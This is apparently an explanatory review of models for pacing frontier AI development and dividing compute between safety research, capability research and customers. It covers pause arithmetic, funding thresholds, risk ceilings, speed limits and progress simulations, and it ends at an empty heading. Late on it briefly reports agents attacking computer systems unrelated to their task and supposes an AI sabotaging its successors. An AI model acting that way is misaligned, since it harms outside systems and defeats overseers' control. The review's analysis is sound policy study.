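Here h(F) is the state risk per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the speed of progress gives a monthly rate. The last factor, e^(−S), is the fraction of the danger that remains after safety research.

Gan sets σ at 0.086 a month, so a year of research at the usual share adds 12 × 0.086, or about 1.03, to S. Since e^(−1.03) is 0.36, that year of research cuts the hazard from every later model to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calculates the same figure. A second year cuts the hazard to about 13 percent.

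### When does delay lower the risk?

During a pause, only state risk remains. Suppose the developer keeps 5 percent of its compute on safety during the pause and afterwards continues exactly as it would have done, only with more knowledge. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead and w the current model's state risk per month. A pause then lowers the total risk when

σA > w.

At the start of the takeoff period, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of disaster, and w is only 0.002. A 12-month pause adds 0.018 to the hazard during the wait but cuts A to 0.493. The total hazard is then 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of disaster.

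By month 17, a month's pause adds more risk than it removes, because the developer already has a dangerous system and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. The current model's state risk is 0.18 a month and the hazard ahead is 0.66, so the pause adds about 0.18 and removes about 0.05. In Gan's scenario, pauses of this kind stop helping at month 15.9.

If safety research produces no knowledge, σ is 0 and waiting usually adds risk. The 12-month pause at the start leaves the 1.386 unchanged and adds 0.028, which raises the chance of disaster to about 76 percent. Developing more slowly throughout adds more risk. Cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute makes the takeoff period last 30 months and raises the chance of disaster by 5.4 percentage points. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which adds competing labs to the model, neither the labs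 nor an industry-wide rule would slow development in this case.

Slower development can backfire even if safety research is somewhat productive. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, when 14.8 percent of compute goes to safety, a small cut in capability research raises the hazard if safety productivity is below about 16 percent of the assumed figure. The effect of slowing down also depends on the mix of dangers. If all the danger is step risk, any learning makes delay worthwhile, but if it is all state risk and equally high at every capability level, slower development prolongs the danger however productive the research is.

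Waiting without learning adds risk, with one exception. The calculations for the 12-month pause assume that compute stays fixed. If it keeps growing, the developer resumes with four times as much and passes through the most dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. A year's pause at the start then lowers the chance of disaster by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. This offers little reassurance, because step risk in the model doesn't depend on speed. If rushed gains are more dangerous, the rapid progress after the pause could increase the total risk.

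### Where do the numbers come from?

Some of the inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan supplied the rest.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of disaster at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of disaster under a cap on risk | 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Safety productivity | 0.086 a month | Gan's calculation from the 75 and 40 percent |
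| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months | Gan's assumption |
| Compute shares at full speed | 50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
| Gain in research speed from stronger models | Tenfold | Gan's assumption |
| Split between state and step risk | Half each | Gan's assumption |
| Hazard in the upper half of the capability range | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives its figures "for the sake of example" and expresses high uncertainty about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan treats the 75 percent as the top of a range and also runs the model at 25 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though these aren't forecasts specifically for a full-speed takeoff.

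The 40 percent chance of disaster needs more caution, because safety productivity depends on it. It applies to a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The AI Futures Project expects such a system to make companies slow down, but also choose safer designs, monitor their AI more closely and withdraw models that misbehave. Gan treats the whole improvement as the result of a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research. The safety productivity figure of 0.086 may therefore include risk reduction that would come from the other precautions. Safety productivity would be 0.060 if the pause lowered the chance of disaster only to 50 percent, and 0.117 if it lowered the chance to 30 percent.

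Anthropic's published figures give some support to two of Gan's assumptions. The company's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, a rate Gan considers a fast case. In one week of 2026, about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety, according to the company's best-effort labels.

### Who should give up the compute?

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a regulator decides where extra safety compute should come from. It tries to minimize the chance of disaster, but it can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months or reduce customers' services by more than a fixed amount. In the main case, that amount is 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The value of services grows with the square root of compute multiplied by model quality,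 so losing a unit of compute reduces that value more when customers have less compute.

Taking the compute from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research leaves current service unchanged but delays better models, which also gives safety knowledge more time to build. In the main case, each percentage point of compute taken from capability research therefore removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

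Whether the extra safety justifies the delay depends on how the developer can use its chips after the takeoff period. It then no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its compute. If the freed chips can all serve customers, the customers' share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so a delay postpones a large gain. If the chips suit only training, the customers' share stays at 45 percent, and customers lose much less from a delay. The table compares the sources when customers have already given up enough compute to raise the safety share to 14.8 percent.

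| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Cumulative hazard removed | Services lost (index units) | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if freed chips can serve customers | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they cannot | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period. If customers will get more than that, the extra compute should come from them alone, and if they will get less, some should come from capability research as well.

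This answer is sensitive to the size of the budget and to capability research's share of compute. With a larger budget, customers have less compute left, so they lose more from each further point taken. Once the regulator may take 30.2 percent of their services, capability research becomes the better source of safety compute, even if every freed chip can serve customers. The same happens at the original budget if capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute at full speed. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures the extra safety compute should come from capability research. However, the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

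The threshold also depends on how quickly extra services lose value, which the paper models with an assumed square root. A fourth root raises the threshold to 240 percent, so capability research should always contribute. Without diminishing returns, the threshold is 36.5 percent, and customers should give up the compute even if the freed chips can't serve them. The paper is therefore more useful for showing what a regulator would have to find out than for determining who should give up compute.

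### Why does safety work come early?

In the main case, the timing of safety work matters more than the source of the compute. Holding safety's share of compute at 14.8 percent by reducing service to customers lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 58 percent. Making the same total reduction in service, but mostly early on, lowers it to 51 percent. The best plan of this kind that Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway up its range, at about month 15. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the chance of disaster by less than one additional percentage point.

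The reason is easier to see in a simpler plan, where the developer puts 26 percent of its compute into safety for the first 12 months and 5 percent after that. In that first year it learns 1.64 times as fast as usual, which adds an extra 0.66 to S. At full speed, 88 percent of the cumulative hazard comes after month 12, and the extra knowledge cuts that part almost in half. The chance of disaster is 52 percent, nearly as low as under the best plan.

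Doing safety research early also takes less value away from customers. Over the 18 months, compute grows eightfold and models become ten times as good, so the same customer share is worth about nine times as much at the end as at the start (the square root of 80 is 8.9). The amount learned from a given safety share stays the same throughout.

If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 percent, the best early plan lowers it to 14 percent. The plan cuts the cumulative hazard by about half in both cases, from 0.29 to 0.15 in this case and from 1.39 to 0.71 in the other.

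The AI Futures Project would instead raise the safety share over time. It suggests requiring companies to use perhaps 5 percent of their compute for safety at first, and raising this to around 25 percent once auditors can see that the work isn't mainly advancing capabilities. Because safety and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, companies would have to publish most of what they did with this compute, so that any progress on capabilities would also help their competitors. In Gan's model, by contrast, the regulator can observe and enforce every share from the first day. In practice, the rules may be least ready in the months when the model puts the most compute into safety.

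The AI Futures Project also thinks time late in the takeoff is more valuable, because smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's main scenario, stronger models make capability research ten times as fast but don't speed up safety research at all. That is hard to justify, since many of the same skills would be useful for both. Still, the case for early safety work holds even if stronger models speed up safety research somewhat. Safety would gain compute relative to customers during the takeoff only if safety productivity rose more than 3.16-fold over that period, and even that might not be enough.

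### Why did older models put safety later?

Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* also has a stock of safety technology. As *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes it, society divides its scientists between raising consumption and adding to this stock. It moves more of them into safety as it gets richer, if extra consumption loses value quickly. Jones's 2016 model divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives, and research shifts towards saving lives for the same reason.

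Suppose Jones's γ is 2, so that when people's consumption doubles, an extra dollar adds a quarter as much to their wellbeing. Giving up 1 percent of consumption then means giving up twice as many dollars, but it reduces their wellbeing by only half as much as before. They value their lives at least as much as they did, so they are willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety.

In Gan's model, customers never become less interested in extra services in this way. The regulator's budget gives each unit of service value the same weight at every date, so taking a tenth of customers' services sacrifices far more value at the end, when those services are worth nine times as much. The danger also ends with the takeoff period, so knowledge gained late has little danger left to reduce. Learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety research, not the amount, so waiting for more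 chips doesn't speed up the research.

Changing these assumptions weakens the case for working early. If the part of safety learning that uses compute grew with the square root of total compute, growing compute would no longer be a reason to work early. If the value of services grew only with their logarithm, neither growing compute nor better models would be a reason. But knowledge would still protect against more of the danger if it came early. The older results may be compatible with Gan's, because they describe economic growth over much longer periods. A society could spend a larger share of its income on safety every decade and still want to do most of its alignment research early in a takeoff.

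Jones turned in 2025 to the question of how much to spend on reducing AI risk. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If that risk is spread over 20 years, spending about 5 percent of GDP a year could be worthwhile. This assumes the money removes the whole risk. If it removed half, only half as much spending would be justified.

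In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk is justified, even counting only people alive today. For comparison, the US gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Jones's result is a strong argument for spending more if money can buy safety, but the calculation needs an estimate of how effective the spending is, which is much the same unknown as Gan's σ. Jones also asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Such a tax would raise money from both customers and capability research.

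### Does old knowledge protect against new models?

In the equations, research that halves the danger of the first model in the takeoff period also halves the danger of one that outperforms every human expert. Gan tests this assumption by letting knowledge gradually lose half its value as capability rises from 0 to 1. In the test, the developer pauses for 12 months at the start and moves all its capability-research compute to safety. The pause lowers the chance of disaster by 60 percentage points, from 75 to 15 percent, if knowledge keeps its value, and by 44 points if it loses half.

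Fading knowledge alone moves the best time to pause only from the start to month 2. A threefold rise in safety productivity over the takeoff period also hardly changes it on its own. If both happen together, the best time is month 9, and a pause then lowers the chance of disaster by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start. A developer therefore gains by waiting if early lessons fade and stronger models are also much better at safety research, but this gain is small compared with the gain from pausing at all.

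Safety methods could also work up to some level of capability and then fail together, rather than fading gradually. Hubinger has a similar worry about oversight that relies on people being able to understand what a model is doing. If the extra knowledge from the simple 12-month plan stopped working halfway up the capability range, the chance of disaster would be 71 percent instead of 52, because three quarters of the hazard lies in the upper half. Gan doesn't test this kind of sudden failure. It would be especially harmful to a plan that does most of its safety work early, since the developer would already have used up its budget on methods that no longer worked.

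### Free learning and the end of danger

No measurement supports Gan's assumption that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute. Under that assumption, a developer that did no safety research would still remove about 4 percent of the later hazard every month. The assumption also limits what extra compute can achieve. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent makes learning 36 percent faster if half of it needs dedicated compute, 72 percent faster if all of it does, and only 7 percent faster if a tenth does. In the last case, most learning comes with time and extra compute adds little, so the funding threshold rises to 116 percent, which means capability research should always contribute.

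Free learning may also depend on having new models to study. If so, it would slow during a long pause, when the developer has only its existing models. But in Gan's equations, it continues at the same rate.

The model counts danger only until the end of the takeoff period. Gan's reason is that an AI at that level, if still under control, could help align its successors. This is possible, but it assumes that the hardest part of the problem will be solved without further effort once the developer reaches that level. At full speed, the final AI model's state risk is 0.6 a month. If that risk continued after the takeoff period and fell only as safety knowledge grew, it would add about 7 to the cumulative hazard. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the chance of disaster in that case would be 99.98 percent at full speed and 99.25 percent with a constant safety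 share of 14.5 percent. If only a quarter of the state risk continued, the figures would be 96 and 85 percent.

Continuing danger barely changes who should give up the compute. The funding threshold rises only from 63.5 to 65.8 percent when all of the final state risk continues. But a rule for deciding who gives up compute would be of little use to a regulator facing a 99 percent chance of disaster.

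The paper also varies several other inputs. In the results below, customers fund early safety work, with the usual budget of 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff period.

| Change to the main scenario | Chance of disaster | Funding threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 63.5% |
| State risk is a quarter of the hazard | 51% | 65.3% |
| State risk is three quarters of the hazard | 51% | 61.8% |
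| Half the hazard is in the upper half of the capability range | 51% | 63.2% |
| A 12-month pause would lower the risk to 30%, not 40% | 43% | 64.5% |
| A 12-month pause would lower the risk only to 50% | 58% | 62.0% |
| Takeoff takes 36 months at full speed | 25% | 60.9% |

The chance of disaster depends heavily on the length of the takeoff period, because a developer with 36 months has twice as long to learn before the most dangerous stage. It also depends on the judgment about the pause, which determines safety productivity. When the hazard arrives and how it divides between state and step risk make almost no difference.

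## What if nobody knows how much research alignment needs?

Gan's results depend heavily on safety productivity, which nobody has measured. Funders and regulators still have to act, and they can either assign probabilities to the amount of work alignment might need or look for rules that work across a wide range of possibilities.

### Equal odds for every factor of ten

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple way to assign the probabilities. Each problem has a difficulty D, measured in resources such as researcher-years. Researchers solve it completely once they have spent D, and not at all before then. If they don't know even the order of magnitude of D, they can treat it as equally likely to fall in any factor-of-ten range between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. This is a log-uniform prior (a prior is the set of probabilities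 someone holds before seeing any results). The chance of success by the time they have spent z is

ln(z/x)/ln(y/x).

Suppose alignment needs between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each of the four factors of ten in that range then has a 25 percent chance of containing the true requirement. Doubling the total effort raises the chance of having done enough by ln 2/ln 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points, whether the field goes from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years or from 100,000 to 200,000. The second doubling takes 100 times as much work, so each extra researcher-year adds a hundredth as much on average.

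The upper limit is a guess, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If the limit were a hundred times higher, at 100 million, the gain from a doubling would only fall to 5 points.

If the number of researchers stays constant, the first years of a pause are the most useful. Suppose 1,000 researchers have already put in 1,000 researcher-years without success. Another year gives them a 10 percent chance of a solution, the year after adds 6 percentage points, and the tenth year adds 1.4. If the field instead doubled its cumulative effort every year, each year would add the same 10 points.

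Failure to solve alignment is also evidence about how much research it needs, since it rules out any amount less than what has already been done. The table shows what researchers should then expect from the next doubling of their total effort. The last two columns assume that they initially saw a 50 percent chance that no amount of research would produce a solution.

| Researcher-years spent without success | Next doubling succeeds, if a solution certainly exists | Next doubling succeeds, if it may not | Chance that a solution exists |
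|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5% | 3.8% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4.3% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 5.0% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 6.0% | 20% |

The prospects in the second column improve with every failure because the prior guarantees a solution by 1,000,000 researcher-years, which is a poor assumption for alignment. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt multiplies the odds by the chance of eventual success, which makes work on a problem that is probably impossible look much less valuable.

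Alignment may be many problems instead of one. Cotton-Barratt argues that a field of separate problems also has roughly logarithmic returns if their difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, because each doubling of effort then solves a similar number of them. But this assumes each solution is useful by itself. If a system is safe only when researchers have solved every problem, the chance of safety depends mostly on the hardest one.

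In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) used the prior to compare safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. The median guesses of a few colleagues were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that the late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total, and that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem. Since extra work is worth less when it adds to a larger total, work on the early case was 0.22 × 10 × 1.5 = 3.3 times as valuable. If current work also attracts more work later, work on the late case is instead about 50% more valuable. The colleagues disagreed widely, with guesses for the ratio of total work ranging from 1.4 to 30.

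### When the prior misleads

A log-uniform prior represents ignorance, so anything researchers know about a problem should change it. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of Covid vaccines. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared, but doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million clearly wouldn't have solved the problem, since nobody could supply billions of people for that amount, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion had a real chance. Similarly, if any alignment solution needs at least 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, there is no chance of completing it in the first 999.

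The post lists other exceptions. Some work, such as paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, has no diminishing returns. Other problems may be impossible, or may have no plan of attack, as with teleportation. People disagree about whether alignment has a plan of attack. Another commenter cites a report that MIRI, an AI safety research organisation, saw no promising way to attack the core of the alignment problem.

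Measuring difficulty in researcher-years also assumes that every researcher-year is equally useful. But doubling the staff does not speed up the work in the introductory example, where ten theoretical results have to come one after another.

### When should a funder spend?

A funder who doesn't know when AI will arrive can spend on alignment now or invest the money and spend more later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, look for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success. In their model, the funder can spend on research or on gaining influence over AI developers, and earns a return on unspent money.

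With their best-guess settings, the stock of research R changes at a yearly rate of

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R,

where x is yearly spending on research. Doubling the spending therefore produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and existing research becomes obsolete at 3 percent a year. Influence has even steeper diminishing returns and loses half its value in under three years.

Research and influence together determine preparedness, N. If AGI arrives when preparedness is N, the chance of success is

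1/(1 + e^(−l(N − N₀))),

an S-shaped curve that reaches 50 percent at N₀ and is steeper when l is larger. The funder weights this chance by the probability that AGI arrives in each year. It also discounts later years by 2 percent a year, to allow for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

In this model, a harder problem starts with a lower chance of success and has a flatter curve. The table shows the best average share of capital for the funder to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Ranges appear where Cook and Corlouer give different figures for the same case.

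| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI came in 2022 | Extra preparedness for even odds | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 5 units | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 22 units | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 64 units | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending at most 3 percent, which is less than any of these rates. In the medium case with AGI expected by 2040, the best schedule does 15 percent better than constant spending of 4 percent a year. In the hard case with AGI expected by 2050, it does less than 2 percent better.

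A harder problem therefore calls for faster spending if AGI is close and slower spending if it is decades away. The S-shaped curve helps explain why. In the hard case, an extra unit of preparedness adds 0.19 percentage points to the chance of success at the start but 1.25 at the midpoint. A funder with enough time can save until it can reach the steep part of the curve. Under a log-uniform prior, by contrast, the earliest work within the plausible range always adds the most per researcher-year.

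The curve can represent an unknown threshold if the chance of success is the probability that the threshold is no higher than N. But the funder knows the shape of the curve when it chooses a schedule. Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of the inputs and looked for the schedule with the best average result. The best constant rate was only 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best schedule with one change of rate was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These figures come from few simulations, but they are a better guide than the table's 35 percent for a funder that doesn't know how hard alignment is.

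Better information about arrival dates would also help. According to Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, a funder that went from being nearly certain of medium timelines to nearly certain of short ones would do 40 percent better by switching to the new best schedule. If it went from short to medium timelines instead, switching would make it 20 percent better off.

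The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook reports spending no more than five minutes thinking about some of them. More than half of the money Cook and Corlouer counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt the following month. With half the assumed money, a funder's discounted chance of success falls from 32 percent to 22. With a tenth of the money, it falls to 9 percent, and the funder should save more. Cook and Corlouer consider the model's treatment of other people's research its biggest weakness. If universities and AI companies do most of the research, the funder's schedule makes little difference. The funder in the model also can't delay AGI, so the model can't be used to compare paying for research with paying to delay AGI.

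### A cap on risk and a cap on delay

A regulator that slows AI development may want to promise both that the danger will stay low and that a foreign rival won't catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when the regulator can keep both promises without knowing safety productivity. The model of the takeoff period is the same as before. A risk ceiling limits the hazard to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

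Without any safety knowledge, the final model of the takeoff period would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Research has to halve that risk about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling (2^5.8 ≈ 57). At the productivity Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, a developer that put all its compute into safety could halve the risk every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures).

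The developer has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If research were half as productive as the fitted value, the halvings would take 34.4 months, and no policy could keep both promises. The lowest productivity at which the developer could finish in time is

17.2/30 = 0.57

of the fitted value. A regulator that can't rule out anything lower has to give up one of the promises or relax it. Doubling the ceiling saves one halving and lowers the minimum to 0.47, while a deadline of 24 months lowers it to 0.41. If productivity might be almost zero, no ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard is safe to promise.

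A ceiling on monthly hazard also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. A developer that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of disaster, slightly more than the 75 percent in Gan's full-speed scenario.

### Learning first

The minimum of 0.57 is too generous, because a developer that spends all its compute on safety never builds the final model. Gan's solution is a policy called learn-then-replay. The developer spends all its compute on safety research for the first 12 months, during which capability does not advance. It then follows the original full-speed path exactly, with a one-year delay.

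Growing compute makes this much easier. Total compute quadruples during the year of learning, so 12.5 percent of it is then as much as 50 percent was a year earlier. The developer can therefore repeat its original capability research with 12.5 percent of its compute and put the other 87.5 percent into safety.

Under this policy, both promises hold if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. This threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because the developer also has to offset step risk. At full speed, step risk equals state risk, so the total hazard is twice the state risk alone and has to be halved one more time. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

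At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of disaster. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, it could choose a version that reduces this loss, with 7.5 months of learning and 40 percent of compute on safety afterwards.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps the ceiling | Risk at fitted productivity | Five-year services lost | Two-year services lost |
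|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put 5% into safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |

Ruling out low productivity would therefore save customers about 9 percent of five years' worth of services, which is a good reason to try to measure productivity.

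The five-year loss of 13 percent makes the policy look easier than it would be. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, and the loss is modest only because services become much more valuable later. Compute might also grow more slowly than Gan assumes, since a company with no paying customers for two and a half years would struggle to buy chips. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed, customers wait 48 months and lose 43 percent of five years' services, although the required productivity falls to 0.59.

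Learn-then-replay also relies on early lessons protecting later models. If knowledge loses half its value over the takeoff period, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07, which is above the fitted value. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive as models improve, the policy needs 0.64, but the best possible policy might need as little as 0.22, so a later start might work much better.

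But a developer that starts its pause later can exceed the ceiling before it begins learning. Month 9 was the best start for a 12-month pause in the earlier case where lessons fade and research becomes more productive, but that comparison ignored the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.15 a month, three times Gan's, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 stay within it. The developer doesn't learn enough from an earlier pause to protect the last models, and has already exceeded the ceiling by the time a later one starts.

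### Fixing the shares instead

A regulator could instead fix how a developer divides its compute. In Gan's main example, 7.7 percent goes to capability research, 25 percent to safety and the rest to customers. The takeoff period then ends at month 30 no matter how productive safety research is. Uncertainty about that productivity affects only the risk, whereas under a ceiling it affects the delay. Gan compares this to the choice between prices and quantities in economics, where a pollution tax fixes the price of polluting and leaves the amount uncertain, while a quota does the reverse.

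The table compares the fixed shares with a simple way of enforcing the ceiling, in which the developer slows down only when it reaches the ceiling and moves the freed compute to safety. The chance of disaster at full speed is set at 75 percent in every row.

| Safety productivity | Delay with fixed shares | Risk with fixed shares | Delay with the ceiling | Risk with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
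| Fitted value | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

The ceiling does so badly because at full speed the hazard doesn't reach it until month 13. The developer does little safety work before then and spends many months near the limit afterwards. But learn-then-replay stays within the same ceiling and leaves a 2 percent risk at the fitted productivity. The result therefore supports early safety work more than it counts against ceilings.

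It also depends on keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent in every row, so the rows with less productive safety research also assume less dangerous models. If the models stay equally dangerous, halving the productivity of safety research raises the full-speed risk to 94 percent. The ceiling then lowers it to 88 percent, with a delay of 33 months.

Fixed shares can't guarantee safety either. At a hundredth of the fitted productivity, they raise the risk to 80 percent, because slowing down without learning adds risk. Gan also tested a split of 8 percent for capability research, 50 percent for safety and 42 percent for customers in ten versions of the model, including one with a quarter of the fitted productivity. This split lowered the risk in all ten, with a delay of at most 11.5 months and a loss of about 5 percent of five-year services. It kept the hazard below 0.5 a month, but that limit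 is ten times the ceiling in the main scenario.

### A speed limit for a regulator that knows less than the firm

A regulator may also know less than the firm about how dangerous the technology is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either good or bad for society. A firm learns which it is by scaling the technology up and by waiting, but it can't undo any scaling. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn. It knows that the firm is more willing than society to take risks, but not exactly what the firm wants.

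The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would take the technology by each date if it were in charge and had only its own information, and sets that as the maximum. It updates the later limits as it learns more. The firm can go more slowly, and it pays no tax as long as it stays within the limit.

For example, suppose scaling up is worth 10 to society if the technology is good and −10 if it is bad, while the firm gains 10 or loses only 4. Society should go ahead if the chance that the technology is good is above 50 percent, but the firm wants to go ahead if it is above 29 percent. If the firm holds back, it must think the chance is below 29 percent, so society would want it to hold back too. The firm's private knowledge can therefore only make development more cautious than the limit requires, and only when caution is good for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo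 prove that the argument still holds when the firm makes a series of choices and may slow down to wait for news.

The speed limit gives society the highest expected value in the worst case the regulator considers possible. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, but other rules can guarantee as much. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), achieved this with a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments. But if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee in the newer model that the regulator never has a reason to replace later. This matters for AI policy because companies are less likely to plan around a rule they expect the government to abandon.

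The model gives no figure for the limit, and how much caution the model implies depends on how people learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, a developer can learn as fast from its first model as from its last, so it should do much of its learning before it scales up.

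Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to safety research by letting a bad technology become good at some rate, which may be slower at larger scales. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, and waiting also gives researchers time to make the technology safe. But to set the limit, the regulator has to know how quickly research makes a bad technology good, which is close to what Gan's regulator doesn't know.

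## What do simulations of AI progress say about alignment?

Anyone setting a limit on the pace of AI development needs to know how much time it would gain, and this became a practical question in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter urging the US government to back joint work with other countries on ways to control the speed of automated AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. About a week later, the AI Futures Project published its first proposals for US rules.

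In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. Amodei cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and warned that more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments.

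At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project replied the next day with estimates of how much time these steps would gain.

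### How the simulation works

The estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates how quickly AI takes over the research that produces better AI. Its main inputs are computing power and labour. It takes METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete and extends the trend until AI can do all of a company's coding. The trend slows if computing power or staff grow more slowly, and speeds up as AI contributes more to the research.

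The simulation then tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. When AI matches the best human researcher at this skill, it has fully automated AI research. After that, progress speeds up if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, it slows until the company gets more compute. The later milestones are AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence.

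A policy changes the simulation's inputs. A limit on research compute leaves less for experiments, and a waiting period makes researchers work with older models. The estimated delay is how much later AI reaches a milestone with the policy than without it. An online policy explorer shows example trajectories.

A small example shows the effect of a waiting period. Suppose each new model needs as much research as people could do in three months at today's speed, and doubles the speed of research once it is in use. Without a waiting period, the second model is ready after 4.5 months, the fourth after 5.6 and the sixth after 5.9. If the company must wait two months before using each model, and meanwhile continues its research with the best model it is allowed to use, the same three models are ready after 5.5, 8.0 and 9.25 months. The wait delays the second model by one month and the sixth by more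 than three, because without it the later models would arrive within weeks of each other.

### Where safety research appears

None of the stages or milestones measures alignment. The simulation would give the same dates whether an AI that fully automates research is trustworthy or is sabotaging its successors.

Safety research does appear in one calculation, but only as a source of faster progress. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety research and at least 70 percent to serve customers, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The simulation counts the safety research as another 5 percent spent on capabilities, because some safety findings also make models more capable. In the simulation, moving compute from customers to safety would therefore make dangerous systems arrive slightly sooner and produce no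 benefit.

GATE, an earlier simulation by Epoch AI, uses a different estimate of what AGI requires. According to the AI Futures Project, it bases the necessary training compute on comparisons with the human brain, and divides software and hardware research into many tasks that AI gradually takes over. Automation makes software more efficient, which has the same effect as adding training compute and so lets AI take over more tasks. With GATE's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. Safety work has no role in this loop either, so slowing the loop in the model would postpone AGI without making it safer.

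### How much time the proposals would gain

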